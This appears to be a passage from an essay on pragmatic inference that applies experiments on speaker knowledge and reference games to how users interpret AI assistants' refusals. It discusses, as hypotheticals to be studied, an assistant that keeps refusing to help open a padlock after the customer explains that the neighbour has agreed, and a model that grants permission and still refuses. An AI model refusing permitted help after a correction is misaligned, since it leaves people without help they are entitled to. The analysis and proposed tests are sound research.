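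A speaker's knowledge also matters. Bergen and Grodner (2012), in *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences*, found that readers' inferences from "some" depended on whether the speaker was in a position to know about "all". In another experiment that Wu and Cai describe, a speaker looks in a refrigerator and mentions the bananas and apples but not the pears. People were about twice as likely to attribute the omission to inability rather than unwillingness if the speaker wasn't a native speaker.

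### Adults, children and ChatGPT

More recent experiments use a game with very few words. Suppose a player sees a blue square, a red square and a green circle, and her partner can send only "square", "red", "circle" or "green". If the partner sends "square", she should choose the blue square, because a partner who meant the red one would have sent "red".

In *Listeners Adapt to Speakers’ Pragmatic Competence*, Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues had 96 people play such a game with two partners. One partner chose messages in this cooperative way, while the other picked at random among the true messages. Players mostly chose the blue-square kind of answer with both partners, but gradually became more confident with the cooperative partner and less confident with the random one.

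They were right to keep choosing that answer. A random partner who means the blue square has to send "square", but one who means the red square sends it only half the time. If each object is equally likely at the start,

$$P(\text{blue} \mid \text{“square”}) = \frac{1 \times \frac{1}{3}}{1 \times \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{3}} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Words that nobody chose with care can therefore still be evidence, provided the listener knows what the alternatives were.

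People don't necessarily use that evidence. In *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, Mayn (2026) told players that their messages came from a very simple program that picked any true description at random. The players mostly read the messages literally and ignored the alternatives. They were also more likely to read a message literally when they thought it came from a four-year-old rather than an adult. Responses varied a good deal around the average, and some people in Mayn's experiments on learning about a partner didn't adapt at all.

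In the result most relevant to AI assistants, players read a message literally more often when they believed it came from ChatGPT than when they believed it came from an adult. Yet when asked directly, they rated ChatGPT's ability to convey and understand implied meanings as very high. Mayn suggests that working out an implied meaning takes effort, which people are more willing to make for another person. Alternatively, players may have thought ChatGPT was capable but doubted that it had chosen the message with them in mind.

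### Stock phrases and chosen words

These findings suggest how much a user should read into a refusal. Suppose the hardware retailer's assistant says, "I can't help with opening locks because it puts other people's property at risk." A customer who thinks this is a stock phrase should conclude that he won't get help, but he learns little about why. If he thinks the assistant wrote the sentence for his request, he has reason to think it is concerned about property and perhaps doubts that the shed is his.

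Either belief could be right. GPT-4o mostly used one stock sentence when it refused without giving a reason, so a customer has good reason to read little into it. But if an assistant uses one stock phrase only for crime and another only for medical questions, the phrase shows how it classified the request, even if it classified it wrongly. Mayn's players ignored that kind of information when they thought a program had picked the message at random, so users who recognise boilerplate may discount it too heavily.

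No one seems to have tested which belief users hold. Mayn's result suggests they would read less into an assistant's wording than into a person's. The interviews about emotional support suggest the opposite, since one user felt ashamed even after a bare refusal. Choosing a coloured square involves no risk of embarrassment, so people may respond differently when a message seems to be about them.

It is also unclear how users learn to recognise a phrase as boilerplate. One of those interviewees had learned to spot stock refusals through regular use. But in Grodner and Sedivy's follow-up, unnecessary adjectives alone didn't clearly stop people from drawing the usual inference, so some users may see the same refusal many times and still take it personally. An experiment could show all participants the same refusal, tell some that a filter inserts it automatically and others that the model wrote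 it for this request, then ask them what the assistant disapproves of.

### When the user takes something back

Users imply things too, sometimes by accident. Suppose a customer writes, "My neighbour's away until Sunday. How do I get the padlock off his shed?" The assistant could reasonably suspect a burglary. The customer then adds, "His cat's shut in there and he's asked me to let it out." If the assistant still refuses because the customer has no permission, it is relying on an implication the customer has already withdrawn.

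The phone conversations are the best guide to this case because people often correct a misunderstanding by adding a fact, without saying that they are taking back what they implied. The large models did worst on those conversations. The results for explicit cancellations suggest that the customer might do better to say directly, "I'm not breaking in. He's asked me to open it." His correction also has to make clear that the neighbour has agreed. "He won't mind" leaves that open, much as the robot's refusal to punch Alice left open whether it would punch Bob.

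An assistant can understand a correction without believing it, and if it can't check the story, it may have good reason to go on refusing. But if it only repeats that opening other people's locks is wrong, the customer can't tell whether it disbelieved him or missed what he said.

Asking a model what the customer meant wouldn't show whether it will act on the correction. GPT-5.1 lowered its confidence in Lisa's incomplete instructions but didn't ask her any questions when it could. Similarly, a model might say that the customer has permission and then refuse as if he didn't. A direct test would compare how often a model refuses when the customer mentions the cat at the start, only after a refusal, or not at all.
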